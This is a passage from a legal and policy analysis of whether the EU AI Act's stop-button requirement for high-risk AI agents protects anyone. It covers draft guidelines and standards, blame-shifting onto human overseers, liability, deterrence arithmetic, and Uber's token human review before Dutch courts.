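The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk, so they set no response time or test for a stop button. The Commission plans separate guidelines on how to comply with the high-risk requirements, and others on how responsibilities are divided among the firms that supply a system. None of these guidelines will be legally binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on what the Act means.

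The consultation on the draft closed in July 2026, and the Commission had not adopted a final version by 20 November, according to The Legal 500. Under the draft, a firm can't escape the high-risk category by putting a person in charge of the system, because the Act requires human oversight of systems already classed as high-risk, and that oversight doesn't affect the classification.

Under the draft, a provider can't avoid the high-risk category by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service if its marketing promotes them. It would be consistent for the Commission to also reject a stop button that formally exists but that no one can press in time. But this is a guess about guidelines that the Commission hasn't yet published.

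### The European standards

The standards may matter more than the guidelines. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) explains that the Act presumes a system complies if it conforms to a harmonised standard, meaning one whose reference appears in the EU's Official Journal. An authority can still rebut the presumption, but it would have to show that a provider broke the law despite following the standard. If the oversight standard required only a working button, the lenient reading of Article 14 would prevail in practice, whether or not it is the better one.

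In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies to write the standards. The bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then a new deadline of August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only the standard on quality management.

Human oversight now has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-3, which is no longer confidential. DIN, the German standards body, opened it to public comment from 7 August to 7 October 2026 (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). DIN's abstract describes terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for oversight that are not specific to any sector, and mentions neither a response time nor a test of overseers.

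A single deadline would make little sense in a standard that covers both CV screening and power grids. The standard could still tell providers to measure how long the system takes to stop and compare that with how long it takes to cause harm, and the standards bodies can change the draft in response to comments. But Nannini and colleagues cite a forecast by The Future Society, a policy organisation, that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". As of late November 2026, no official guideline or finished standard sets a time limit or a test for the stop button.

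### What a court would have to decide

The strict reading has better support, though a provider may rely on other safeguards for faults that happen too fast for a person to respond. The strict reading gives the word "effectively" some meaning and fits the stated aim of oversight, while the lenient reading rests mostly on what the Act leaves out. Step 3 is therefore probably wrong about the law. It could still be right about how people apply the law, because they have no official test and a checklist is the easiest thing to use.

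A court or standard that adopted the strict reading would have to specify what a stop must prevent. The recruitment agent may fail the requirement if the recruiter must be able to save the first applicant, but pass if she only has to be able to save most of them.

It would also have to choose whom to test. An alert, well-trained recruiter with nothing else to do may stop the agent in time when an ordinary recruiter doesn't. Article 14(4)(b) suggests testing the ordinary recruiter, since the legislators expected overseers to trust the system too much. But if she fails because her employer gave her forty agents to watch, the fault may lie with the employer, as the deployer under Article 26, and not with the provider.

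The hardest choice may be what success rate to require. In the earlier experiments with approval prompts, people refused at most about three-quarters of the bad requests. A court that expected overseers to succeed nine times in ten would rule out nearly every arrangement that depends on a person, but the word "effectively" would mean little if the court accepted one success in ten.

No court can consider this question until Article 14 starts to apply to recruitment agents in December 2027, and a reference to the Court of Justice usually takes more than a year after that. The Act covers high-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date only if their design changes significantly afterwards or they are intended for use by public authorities. Those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A provider that sells a recruitment agent to private employers in November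 2027 could therefore keep a useless stop button as long as it doesn't significantly change the agent's design.

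## Do stop mandates make risky systems look supervised and shift the blame?

A stop button that no one can press in time probably violates the EU AI Act, but it could still reassure the people who approve, buy or live with a risky AI system. It could also make the overseer a convenient person to blame when the system fails. Critics make both claims in step 4 of their argument, but either could be true without the other. For example, a firm might buy an agent because it has a stop button and still accept the blame when the agent goes wrong.

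### Green's study of oversight policies

The main evidence that oversight rules make flawed systems acceptable is about government algorithms. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 documents that require or recommend such oversight. Green searched for recent laws on AI and privacy, followed up academic and news coverage, and collected documents on two controversial kinds of American software. One predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, and the other predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home. The 41 documents are 23 laws and bills, eight pieces of official guidance and ten documents about the software. This isn't a random sample, so the numbers below don't show how common each approach is worldwide.

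| What the policy asks for | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on decisions made "solely" by a machine | 20 | the GDPR, the EU's data protection law | a token human is enough to escape the limits |
| A person who is free to reject the algorithm's advice | 14 | Canada's rule that a person makes the final decision in high-impact federal cases | people often reject the advice when it is right |
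| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | no policy defines "meaningful", and the usual ingredients don't reliably help |

Green first finds that people mostly can't do what these policies require. London police officers judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, which increased detention and often widened racial gaps. Explanations of an algorithm's output sometimes made people trust wrong advice more. But Green also cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors.

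His second finding is that the policies still legitimise flawed algorithms. He supports this with cases and reasoning, not measurements. For example, Austria's public employment service uses an algorithm to help decide what support job seekers get. The agency praised the algorithm as objective and precise, but when people raised concerns, it described the result as only a "second opinion" for a person to review. The agency could therefore take credit for the algorithm's accuracy and point to the human reviewer whenever someone questioned the result.

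Green thinks that if officials don't trust an algorithm without frequent human corrections, they should improve it or stop using it. He would also make agencies justify such tools in public before adopting them.

### Do his findings apply to fast agents?

Green studied people who judge individual predictions or decisions as an algorithm produces them, whereas a stop button is for someone watching a system that acts by itself. A judge can take time over a risk score, and nothing happens to the defendant until the judge decides. The clerk watching the payments agent has only seconds to stop a payment, which goes out if she does nothing.

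The finding that people make poor overseers therefore applies only partly to people supervising AI agents. Predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again is hard for anyone, and a judge may never learn whether she was right to override the score. An error such as an agent paying the same supplier forty times is much easier to spot. But the clerk has far less time than the judge, and the experiments with AI agents suggest that people miss many faults even when the agent waits for them to respond.

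The finding about legitimacy depends on who can block a system. Courts, legislators and protesters can block a government algorithm, so a reassuring safeguard may determine whether the agency gets to use it. A private firm doesn't need anyone's permission to buy an accounts agent. Its stop button can reassure only the firm's managers, staff and business partners, who may not have objected anyway.

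### Does a stop button make a system more acceptable?

The legitimacy charge combines three claims that researchers could test separately:

- people trust a system more when they learn that a person can stop it;
- organisations deploy systems that they would otherwise have rejected;
- regulators and courts accept the person as a safeguard.

The claim about trust has some indirect support. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman that found people considered a legal decision less legitimate the more AI was involved in it. Crootof and colleagues infer that adding a human could make a decision look more legitimate even if the human's reasons are poor. That is plausible, but the study was about who makes a decision rather than who can interrupt one. In the study, the source of the data also mattered far more to people than who or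 what made the decision.

There seems to be no published experiment on whether a stop button itself reassures people, though one would be easy to run. Researchers could describe the same payments agent to three groups. The first would hear nothing about a stop, and the second would hear that a clerk can stop the agent. The third would also hear that the clerk needs 90 seconds to stop it and that payments become final after 10. If the second group trusted the agent more than the first did, the button would be reassuring. If the third group trusted it as much as the second did, the button would be reassuring even to people who knew it was too slow. With about 385 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in approval from 50% to 60%.

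People may also trust an AI system more as they get worse at supervising it. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) reports that people came to rely more on AI tools that gave them direct answers, and then became worse at detecting even obvious errors. An agent that has worked well for months may therefore look well supervised when its overseer has stopped checking. Spatola worries that policymakers will mistake the presence of a human for human judgment.

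### Would firms deploy fewer risky systems without the mandate?

The claim about deployment has the least support. Allegheny County said its screening tool would have few, if any, unintended harmful effects because its staff were willing to use their own discretion. This shows that the county used human oversight to defend the tool, but not that it would have dropped the tool without that oversight.

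There is also some evidence against the claim. Companies already use coding agents, which Article 14 normally doesn't cover, and recruitment software, which it won't cover until December 2027. Repealing the stop requirement would not by itself take any of these systems out of use, and it might make some more dangerous if providers left out the button to save money.

A simple calculation shows how much extra deployment it would take to make a mandate worse than nothing. Suppose a stop prevents a share s of the harm from each faulty system, but the reassurance it offers leads firms to deploy a share g more of them. The mandate increases the total harm if:

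(1 + g) × (1 − s) > 1

If stops prevent 20% of the harm, the mandate does more harm than good once firms deploy over 25% more of these systems. In the payments example, stopping the agent prevented 97.5% of an hour's losses, so firms would have to run more than forty times as many agents before the mandate did more harm than good. But if an agent does all its damage in one instant deletion, the stop prevents none of it, and even one extra system increases the total harm.

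The calculation assumes that the extra systems are as risky as the others, and it leaves out their benefits. It also assumes that firms would install no stop without a mandate, although many would. Still, it suggests that the reassurance matters most for the fastest systems, where the button prevents the least harm. Nobody has measured g, so the claim that stop mandates are worse than nothing is still a guess for most kinds of system.

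### Do courts and regulators accept the human as a safeguard?

The claim about courts and regulators has the best evidence of the three. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept discretion over the sentence. The court required the program to come with a list of concerns about it. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that he would have received the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because the program can't improve sentencing unless it changes some sentences. The Indiana Supreme Court had accepted similar tools in 2010, also relying on the judge's discretion.

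Autopilots are a closer parallel to a stop button. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, explains that under American certification standards, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Certification doesn't cover how well the pilot and the software work together. The regulator accepts a person as the backup for a fast machine, but at least it specifies how much time the person gets.

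The EU's GDPR restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", so firms have a direct incentive to try to escape the restriction by having an employee sign off on each decision. Clyde (2021) argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* that companies need only set up a review department, without reconsidering the technology or its risks.

European authorities have tried to close this loophole. Green quotes British guidance under which the restriction still applies if a person merely rubber-stamps the decision. In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a German credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it, even though the lender formally decided whether to grant the loan. The ruling makes the court less likely to accept a useless stop button under Article 14.

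The AI Act also offers less reward for adding a person, because the system stays in the high-risk category and the provider's other duties still apply. A regulator could neglect to enforce those duties because the stop button looks reassuring.

### Moral crumple zones

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Elish writes that press coverage soon focused on the driver, after video showed her looking down just before the crash. The local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault but didn't rule out charges against the driver.

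The car also had serious faults. Its software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the Volvo's built-in automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time, was disabled whenever Uber's software was driving. Prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Elish calls the driver's position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest the machine absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from its designers. The Uber driver may have been watching a television show, so she probably deserved some of the blame. But she didn't disable the brakes, and Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly.

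Operators don't always end up with the blame. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine to give several patients massive overdoses. Its technicians could see nothing wrong, and investigators had spent months on the accidents and found the manufacturer at fault before they became public. Elish thinks that moral crumple zones, where operators take the blame for failures they had little control over, are most likely to form soon after a highly publicised accident.

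A stop button could make an overseer's position more like the Uber driver's than the technicians'. If the screen showed a warning and the button worked, people can easily say afterwards that the overseer should have pressed it. In experiments on machines that hand control to a person, people eligible for jury service put most of the fault on the human operator, even when the operator probably couldn't have met any reasonable standard of care.

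People can take the blame for a system's mistakes even when speed isn't the problem. Green describes how Detroit police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it. The police chief also blamed a sloppy investigation, and the detective and commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers had time to check the match and should have done so, but police leadership chose to give them an unreliable tool.

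### When is it fair to blame the overseer?

In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, Elish and Hwang (2015) studied the history of autopilots and cruise control and found that people kept focusing on human responsibility even as machines took over more of the work. They described the operator as a "liability sponge" who takes on legal and moral liability when something goes wrong. Crootof and colleagues treat a moral crumple zone as a special case of this, in which the operator also shields someone else. They add that American judges regularly hold the human operator liable for accidents involving robots.

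Crootof and colleagues think a person can legitimately be responsible if she has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. The clerk with a 90-second stop has the power but not the time to save the first payment. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes a related idea, "meaningful human control", which concerns how much a person should influence an action and be aware of it. Philosophers and lawyers developed it to address responsibility gaps, in which nobody seems answerable for what a machine did. Blaming the nearest employee is an easy way to fill such a gap, whether or not she had any control.

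Her fair share of a loss can be stated more exactly:

harm due to the overseer's delay = harm final when she stopped − harm final when a competent overseer would have stopped

Suppose the clerk takes ten minutes to halt the faulty payments agent, and by then €295,000 in payments is final. If tests show that a competent clerk with the same workload needs 90 seconds, €40,000 would have been lost anyway, so her delay caused at most €255,000 of the loss. A firm that never tested how long ordinary overseers take can't make this calculation and has little basis for blaming her.

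Even then, the employer may share responsibility for the €255,000. Crootof and colleagues describe an American program that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. Its maker insists that doctors make the decisions, but a doctor who overrules a high score risks prosecution for overprescribing. Similarly, if the firm punishes false alarms, the clerk takes a risk by intervening.

Crootof and colleagues applied this criticism to the 2021 draft of the AI Act. They warned that its emphasis on what the overseer must be able to do could overload her, or set her up for blame if the system failed. They also objected that the draft didn't require the organisation using a system to train its overseers or give them authority. Article 26(2) of the final Act requires both, but it doesn't limit how many agents one person may have to watch.

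Crootof and colleagues mainly argue that lawmakers should say what the person is for and then make the job possible. They list nine roles, including correcting errors, acting as a backstop when a machine fails, and a "stand-in" role, in which the person is there mainly to show that something has been done. They suspect that many people who oversee algorithms are only stand-ins, though they haven't counted them. A law or a firm could make the clerk a working backstop by capping the number of agents she watches and holding payments long enough for her to react. They admit that the effort may not be worth it, in which case another kind of rule would be better.

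### Who would be liable in the EU for a late stop?

EU law has no specific rule on who must pay when an overseer stops an AI system too late. The Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, so liability depends on the kind of harm and often on national law.

The AI Act allows fines on providers and deployers of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of their main duties, but it doesn't provide for compensation. An employee who watches a system for her firm is neither a provider nor a deployer, so she can't be fined under the Act for pressing the stop button too late.

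Victims have to rely on other laws:

| What the late stop failed to prevent | Whom the victim would normally claim against | Does the overseer's delay protect the provider? |
|---|---|---|
| A faulty safety component injures a member of the public | the provider, under product liability law | generally not |
| A recruitment agent rejects applicants because of their sex or ethnic origin | the employer, under discrimination law | possibly, if the employer then tries to recover its costs |
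| A payments agent loses the firm's own money | the provider, under the contract | possibly, if the contract made the firm responsible for supervision |

Nannini and colleagues include the revised Product Liability Directive among the laws that providers of AI agents must follow. It covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the provider was careless. If a defect and a third party's mistake together cause the harm, the mistake doesn't reduce what the provider owes the victim. A provider therefore couldn't reduce an injured person's compensation by blaming a slow overseer.

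A useless stop button could even help the victim's case. Under the directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it doesn't meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of harm the victim suffered. If Article 14 counts as such a requirement and the button doesn't meet it, the provider would have to rebut the presumption.

But the directive covers only some kinds of harm, such as injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files, and not a lost job or a company's financial losses. A rejected applicant would normally bring a claim against the employer, which generally can't escape liability by blaming the recruiter who watched the agent.

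Blame is easiest to shift between the two companies. A provider can write in its contract that the customer must monitor the agent continuously and stop it at the first sign of trouble. When €40,000 disappears, the provider can say that the customer had a button and didn't use it in time. The customer can reply that nobody could have stopped the agent in time, but it may have to prove this in court, and the contract may cap what it can recover. *Humans Outside the Loop* argues that such contractual limits already distance the makers of AI products from the harm their products cause. It proposes shifting liability from the humans in the loop to those outside it.

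The employee is less likely to pay. In most EU countries, employers are liable to outsiders for their employees' carelessness at work, and several countries limit how much an employer can recover from the employee. European overseers are therefore more likely to become moral crumple zones than liability sponges. The clerk could still lose her job or her reputation, and if someone died, she could be prosecuted for negligence under national criminal law. The Act doesn't stop her employer from disciplining her for failing to press a button in time, even if no one could have pressed it in time.

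## What good is a right to stop if no one can use it in time?

Some defences of stop mandates don't depend on anyone pressing the button. An oversight right is a person's legal or organisational power to monitor, override or stop a system, and it could be useful in three other ways:

- as deterrence, because a firm that must show effective oversight risks a penalty if it deploys a system nobody can supervise;
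- as a source of records, because overseeing a system takes logs, displays and a named person, which auditors and courts can use later;
- as bargaining power for staff who want their employer to withdraw a system.

A recruiter can't stop an agent that sends each rejection within seconds, but her employer might choose a slower agent if it expected to have to explain the arrangement to an authority.

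### Institutionalised distrust

Much of the theory behind this defence comes from Johann Laux's *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, written while the AI Act was still a draft. Laux expects overseers to be unreliable, so he borrows the sociologist Piotr Sztompka's argument that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their institutions. Officials serve limited terms and courts review their decisions, so citizens can trust the system without trusting every official.

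Laux derives six principles for overseeing AI:

- **Justification:** an organisation explains why it uses the system and tests whether its overseers do their job.
- **Periodical mandates:** auditors rotate, so they depend less on repeat business from one client.
- **Collective decisions:** several people decide, in case one of them has bad motives.
- **Limited competence of institutions:** oversight bodies check one another, so none gathers too much power.
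- **Justiciability and accountability:** people harmed by ineffective oversight can complain or go to court.
- **Transparency:** the organisation discloses how its oversight works and whether the human involvement is real.

These principles can conflict. For example, an auditor who moves on quickly has less time to learn how a system works. Laux wrote the principles mainly for public bodies, though he thinks they may suit private firms too.

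Most of the benefits of a right to stop don't require a fast overseer. Laux distinguishes first-degree overseers, who can change a decision before it is made, from second-degree overseers, who can only correct it afterwards, for example by checking the logs. An auditor who discovers in March that an agent unfairly rejected women in January is a second-degree overseer, and her reaction time hardly matters.

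But Laux is defending the reviews, appeals and disclosures around the stop button, not the button by itself. He points out that overseeing a fully automated system might mean only pressing the button, and that if this satisfied Article 14, the article would be "a very thin requirement".

Perez also thinks stopping a system is an institutional practice, not just a technical device. In his theory, the law has to settle what someone can interrupt, who may do it, what evidence justifies it and whose knowledge counts. A firm that has to answer these questions before it deploys an agent may find that nobody can supervise the agent.

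### From the log to the fine

Suppose an AI recruitment agent rejects three hundred applicants within a minute because of gaps in their careers, before the recruiter has time to stop it. Several duties in the AI Act would help someone investigate afterwards.

| Part of the Act | What it requires or allows | What an investigator gains |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 12 and 26(6), logs | the system records events automatically, and the deployer keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | what the agent did, and in what order |
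| Article 26(5), suspension and notice | the deployer suspends a system that may present a risk, and informs the provider and the authority | when the employer says it knew, and whether it kept the agent running |
| Article 73, incident reports | the provider reports and investigates serious incidents, and must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect the inquiry | an early account of the cause, and a better chance of examining the system unchanged |
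| Article 79, market surveillance | the authority evaluates a risky system against the Act's requirements and can order its correction or withdrawal | an opportunity to ask whether the recruiter ever had a real chance to intervene |
| Article 99, fines | the authority can fine a provider or deployer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | a reason for the firm to cooperate, because the size of the fine depends partly on negligence and cooperation |

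The applicants can act without waiting for the employer to report itself. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that they can complain to the market surveillance authority and obtain an explanation of a decision that significantly affects their rights. But if an applicant first suspects bias after seven months, the employer may already have deleted the logs.

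The records may also not identify the overseer, because the Act requires logs to identify the people who check the results only when a system is used for remote biometric identification. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework that uses AI agents to find gaps in a firm's compliance, goes further and treats a missing operator ID as a fault. It also checks whether the overseer can override the system "within operational response time", a condition that the Act doesn't state.

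*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) calls for every agent to have a designated human owner who is actually accountable for it. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes that assessors check for a chart showing who is responsible for what and for logs that reveal any tampering. Naming a responsible person makes an investigation easier, but it also makes that person easier to blame.

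### Was a person able to intervene?

Even a complete log may not show whether a person could have stopped the system in time. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) argues that a record can establish a legal finding only if it classifies events in terms that matter to the law, such as whether a file held protected data, and records the relationships on which the finding depends, such as who had authority at the time. An investigator must know who had the power to stop the system and how long they had to use it, and a plain list of actions contains neither fact.

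For the faulty payments agent, a plain log might record 45 payments and a halt at 90 seconds. An investigator would also need to know when each payment became final, when the screen first showed a problem, and how many other agents the clerk was watching.

Janssen claims only that such information is necessary, not sufficient, because a detailed record can still be false or incomplete. He has planned an experiment in which groups of experts answer the same questions using either plain logs or richer records, but hasn't reported any results.

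The Uber crash in Tempe shows how useful a record of timing can be. According to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, the car's warning to take over came 0.2 seconds before the collision, too late for a human to react. This doesn't excuse the driver for looking away earlier, but it counts against any claim that she ignored a usable warning.

### When does a fine deter?

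A firm that cares only about money will comply if:

p × F > S

Here p is the probability that an authority detects and proves the breach, F is the fine, and S is what the firm saves by not complying.

Suppose a provider saves €200,000 by selling the recruitment agent with a useless stop button, instead of making the agent hold its emails and testing it with recruiters. If the provider expected a fine of €15 million, a 2% chance of paying it would be enough to make the provider comply. But €15 million is a maximum. If the likely fine is €500,000, the chance has to exceed 40%.

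Fines may deter small firms even less, because their maximum is the lower of €15 million and 3% of turnover. A provider with a turnover of €5 million would pay at most €150,000, which is less than it saves by not complying, so the fine wouldn't deter it even if detection were certain. It might worry more about an order to withdraw its only product.

The probability p combines several steps. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the harm comes to light, a 40% chance that the authority then investigates and a 30% chance that it proves the oversight was ineffective. Then:

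p = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 6%

The expected fine is €30,000. If better logs raise the chance of proof to 90%, the chance of a fine, p, rises to 18% and the expected fine to €90,000. That is still too little to deter the provider, and the fine itself would have to exceed about €1.1 million to do so. Good records therefore strengthen deterrence, but this gives a careless firm a reason to keep bad ones unless it expects a large enough penalty for doing so.

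Vague rules weaken deterrence further, because a careful provider might also be fined. If complying reduces the risk of a fine from 18% to 5%, only the 13-point difference gives the provider a reason to comply, and the fine has to exceed about €1.5 million to deter. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine a related problem, the uneven division of responsibility for automation bias between provider and deployer. Deterrence is weaker for both if each can plausibly blame the other.

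The authority also has to apply the strict reading of Article 14. If it accepts any working button, the fine deters only providers that leave the button out.

### A contractual penalty

A customer can also penalise poor oversight through a contract. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* models mathematically how large such a penalty can be. The penalty is a sum that the two sides agree in advance, not a fine under Article 99.

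In the model, customers can't see whether the people behind an AI service could really step in. Those people's ability may also fade while the system works well. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) attributes this to lost practice, because the AI now does the work that kept overseers competent. A provider can reassure the customer by pledging to pay a large sum if the customer can prove that the work failed. A provider with no real experts would find that pledge too risky.

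Customers can't always prove a failure, so the pledge has to exceed their loss:

pledge ≥ loss ÷ chance of proof

Suppose a failure costs the customer €100,000 and she normally has an 85% chance of proving it. If the software that checks the work uses the same underlying model as the software that produced it, the checker may miss the same errors. If this reduces her chance by two-fifths, to 51%, the pledge must be at least €196,000.

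Courts may refuse to enforce such a sum. Under English law, an agreed penalty is unenforceable if it is out of all proportion to the customer's legitimate interest. The paper assumes that courts could recognise preserving human expertise as such an interest, but only where a pledge would show that the expertise exists. The argument is therefore circular, because courts enforce large pledges only if they support real expertise, and providers maintain that expertise only if customers expect courts to enforce the pledges.

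Suppose customers and providers expect courts to enforce m times the loss. In the model, the next expected multiple is:

1 + λ × (share of cases in which m is large enough)

The number λ is the most a court will allow above plain compensation, as a multiple of the loss. The paper sets it at 3 for England, so courts there enforce at most four times the loss. If people start by expecting a multiple of 2, that is enough in 46% of cases, and the next multiple is 1 + 3 × 0.46 = 2.38. The one after that is about 3.12, and the sequence rises to 4. If they start at 1.6, the next two multiples are 1.23 and 1.

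The values 1 and 4 are stable fixed points, because expecting either one leads courts to produce it. The tipping point between them is 1.77. At 1, a pledge can't cover the risk that the customer will fail to prove her case, so it no longer shows whether the provider has real experts.

A provider also can't credibly pledge more than it can pay. In January 2026, some insurers began excluding generative AI from their cover. In the model, a severe and long enough shortage of cover could push expectations below the tipping point, where they might stay even after cover returned.

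The paper acknowledges that no decided case supports the model's key assumption. Software has checked some of the proofs, but it can't check whether judges would behave as the model assumes. The English ceiling comes from litigation over a loan's default interest rate. Courts once accepted a default rate four times the standard one, but that doesn't mean they would reject a higher one. The parties can also write the pledge as a price adjustment, which avoids the rule on penalties, so the paper concludes that the trap can cost them only the extra drafting.

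English law is also an odd guide to an EU duty. For Austria, the model predicts plain compensation as the only stable result, while for negotiated contracts between German businesses, the tipping point is 1.53. Contracts would therefore support the same Article 14 duty more strongly in one member state than in another. And a rejected job applicant has no contract with the provider. The author, Andreas Bauer, runs a compliance firm, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

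The simple formula for the pledge is the most useful part for the records argument. By that formula, if logs raise the customer's chance of proving its case from 51% to 80%, the necessary pledge falls from €196,000 to €125,000. More providers can afford the smaller pledge, and courts are more likely to enforce it.

### Token human review at Uber

Article 14 doesn't apply yet, so there is no direct evidence of whether authorities will enforce it. The closest evidence comes from firms that added a human reviewer and then argued that the GDPR's limits on automated decisions didn't apply to them.

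Uber's software flagged possible fraud by drivers in Britain and Portugal, and Uber then deactivated their accounts, which cost them much of their income. Uber said that a specialist team in Kraków investigated each case. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this review as meaningful human intervention. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, the court relied on Uber's explanation that two employees had to agree before the company deactivated an account.

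The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023. WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, reports that Uber had not heard the drivers' side before deactivating them, and did not show that the team's work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court also had no examples or figures for drivers the team had contacted before making a final decision. It therefore treated the decisions as solely automated, according to Fountain Court Chambers (2023), one of whose barristers had advised the drivers' lawyer.

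The two rulings are good evidence for the records argument. Both courts considered the same team, but the first accepted Uber's description of the team's work, while the second wanted proof. A provider with a stop button could face the same demand, and it would struggle to show that its oversight was effective if it had no record of anyone halting the system in time, even in a test.

The case is weaker evidence of deterrence. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023) reports that in October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. The penalty was for withholding information that the Court of Appeal had ordered Uber to give two drivers, not for the token review itself.

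Overturning the first ruling also took two years, and the dispute over Uber's algorithms continues. In a 2026 collective action, *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* (Rechtspraak), a foundation makes the unproven claim that Uber's methods for setting drivers' pay and allocating rides break the same GDPR rule.

The Kraków reviewers also had time to investigate, so the court didn't have to decide whether review by someone too slow to intervene counts as meaningful oversight. The case did show that judges may look at what a human reviewer actually does, which makes it riskier for a firm to rely on a stop button that no one can use in time.

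### Bargaining power for staff

The bargaining-power argument is the least developed of the three, and nobody seems to have tested it on people who oversee AI agents. Suppose a recruiter tells her manager that the agent rejects too many people with career gaps and that the firm should stop using it. If she has no formal role, the manager can simply keep using it, but if the firm has made her the overseer under Article 26(2), which requires it to give her authority, he has to overrule her to do so.

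If she objects in writing, an investigator can later show that the firm knew about the problem. This raises the chance of proof in the deterrence calculation, so the manager has more reason to listen. She also doesn't need to react quickly, because she is asking him to withdraw the agent next week rather than trying to save one applicant.

Other parts of the law give her some help. Article 26(7) requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them at work. Article 87 extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. But reporting a breach is different from halting a system on a suspicion. The Act doesn't entitle the recruiter to have the agent withdrawn, and it doesn't expressly stop her employer from giving the overseer's job to someone more compliant.

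The Uber drivers' case is the closest real example, although the drivers were subject to the system and didn't oversee it. The App Drivers and Couriers Union (ADCU), which represented them, reports in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* that Uber had to disclose which factors led to the deactivations and how much weight each had, so that workers could reasonably challenge the deactivations. The drivers gained leverage from a right to information, a court willing to enforce it and a union to support them. A recruiter acting alone would have much less leverage.

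### Would logging and liability be enough without a button?

Most of the records would exist without a stop button, because Article 12 requires logs regardless. The records are also useful without one. *Accountability Capture* (2025) describes how regulators use records for enforcement and campaigners use them for scrutiny, and how records can help determine liability.

Liability can also deter careless firms, but it leaves gaps. For example, a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination may have trouble showing how the agent made its decision. Fines under the AI Act can fill some of these gaps because they don't depend on a victim winning a claim.

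If the EU deleted only Article 14(4)(e), the stop-button provision, providers would still have to let overseers monitor the system and override its outputs. Deployers would still have to appoint competent people with authority, and regulators could still fine firms for ineffective oversight. The deterrence and records arguments therefore mostly support Article 14 as a whole and the logging duties.

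Staff would lose more. The recruiter could still reverse the three hundred rejections, but the Act would no longer require that she be able to switch the agent off, so her manager could more easily tell her that the decision wasn't hers.

Regulators would also lose a simple way to test the overseer, which is to introduce a fault and time how long she takes to stop the system. But regulators who check only that the button exists gain very little from the requirement.

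## What could the law require instead of, or besides, a stop button?

A regulator can confirm that a stop button exists without learning whether it protects anyone, because Article 14(4)(e) names a device and not a result. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has studied the alternatives for more than twenty years. His work distinguishes rules by what they tell a firm to do:

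- A prescriptive rule names the means. For example, a firm must fit a stop button.
- A performance standard sets a result that the firm must achieve and test, and leaves the means to the firm. For example, no more than €5,000 in wrong payments may become final before an agent halts.
- A management-based rule requires a process. The firm must assess how its agent could go wrong, write a plan for controlling those risks and follow it.

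*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) adds that under management-based rules, a firm faces a penalty if it has no plan or ignores the one it has. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, points out that few regulations are purely design or purely performance standards. The AI Act mixes all three approaches. Article 14 names a stop button but also requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", and Article 9 requires continuous risk management.

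### What a performance standard could say

None of the AI laws described earlier sets a measurable result for halting an agent. A standard for payments agents might read like this (the figures are invented):

1. In tests with deliberately introduced faults, the halt takes effect within half the time to harm, counted from the first wrong action.
2. A program outside the agent blocks new payments once the agent has sent €20,000 without a person's approval, and recalls the payments that are not yet final.
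3. The firm shows, with 95% confidence, that this automatic trip works at least 99 times out of 100, and repeats the test after any significant change.

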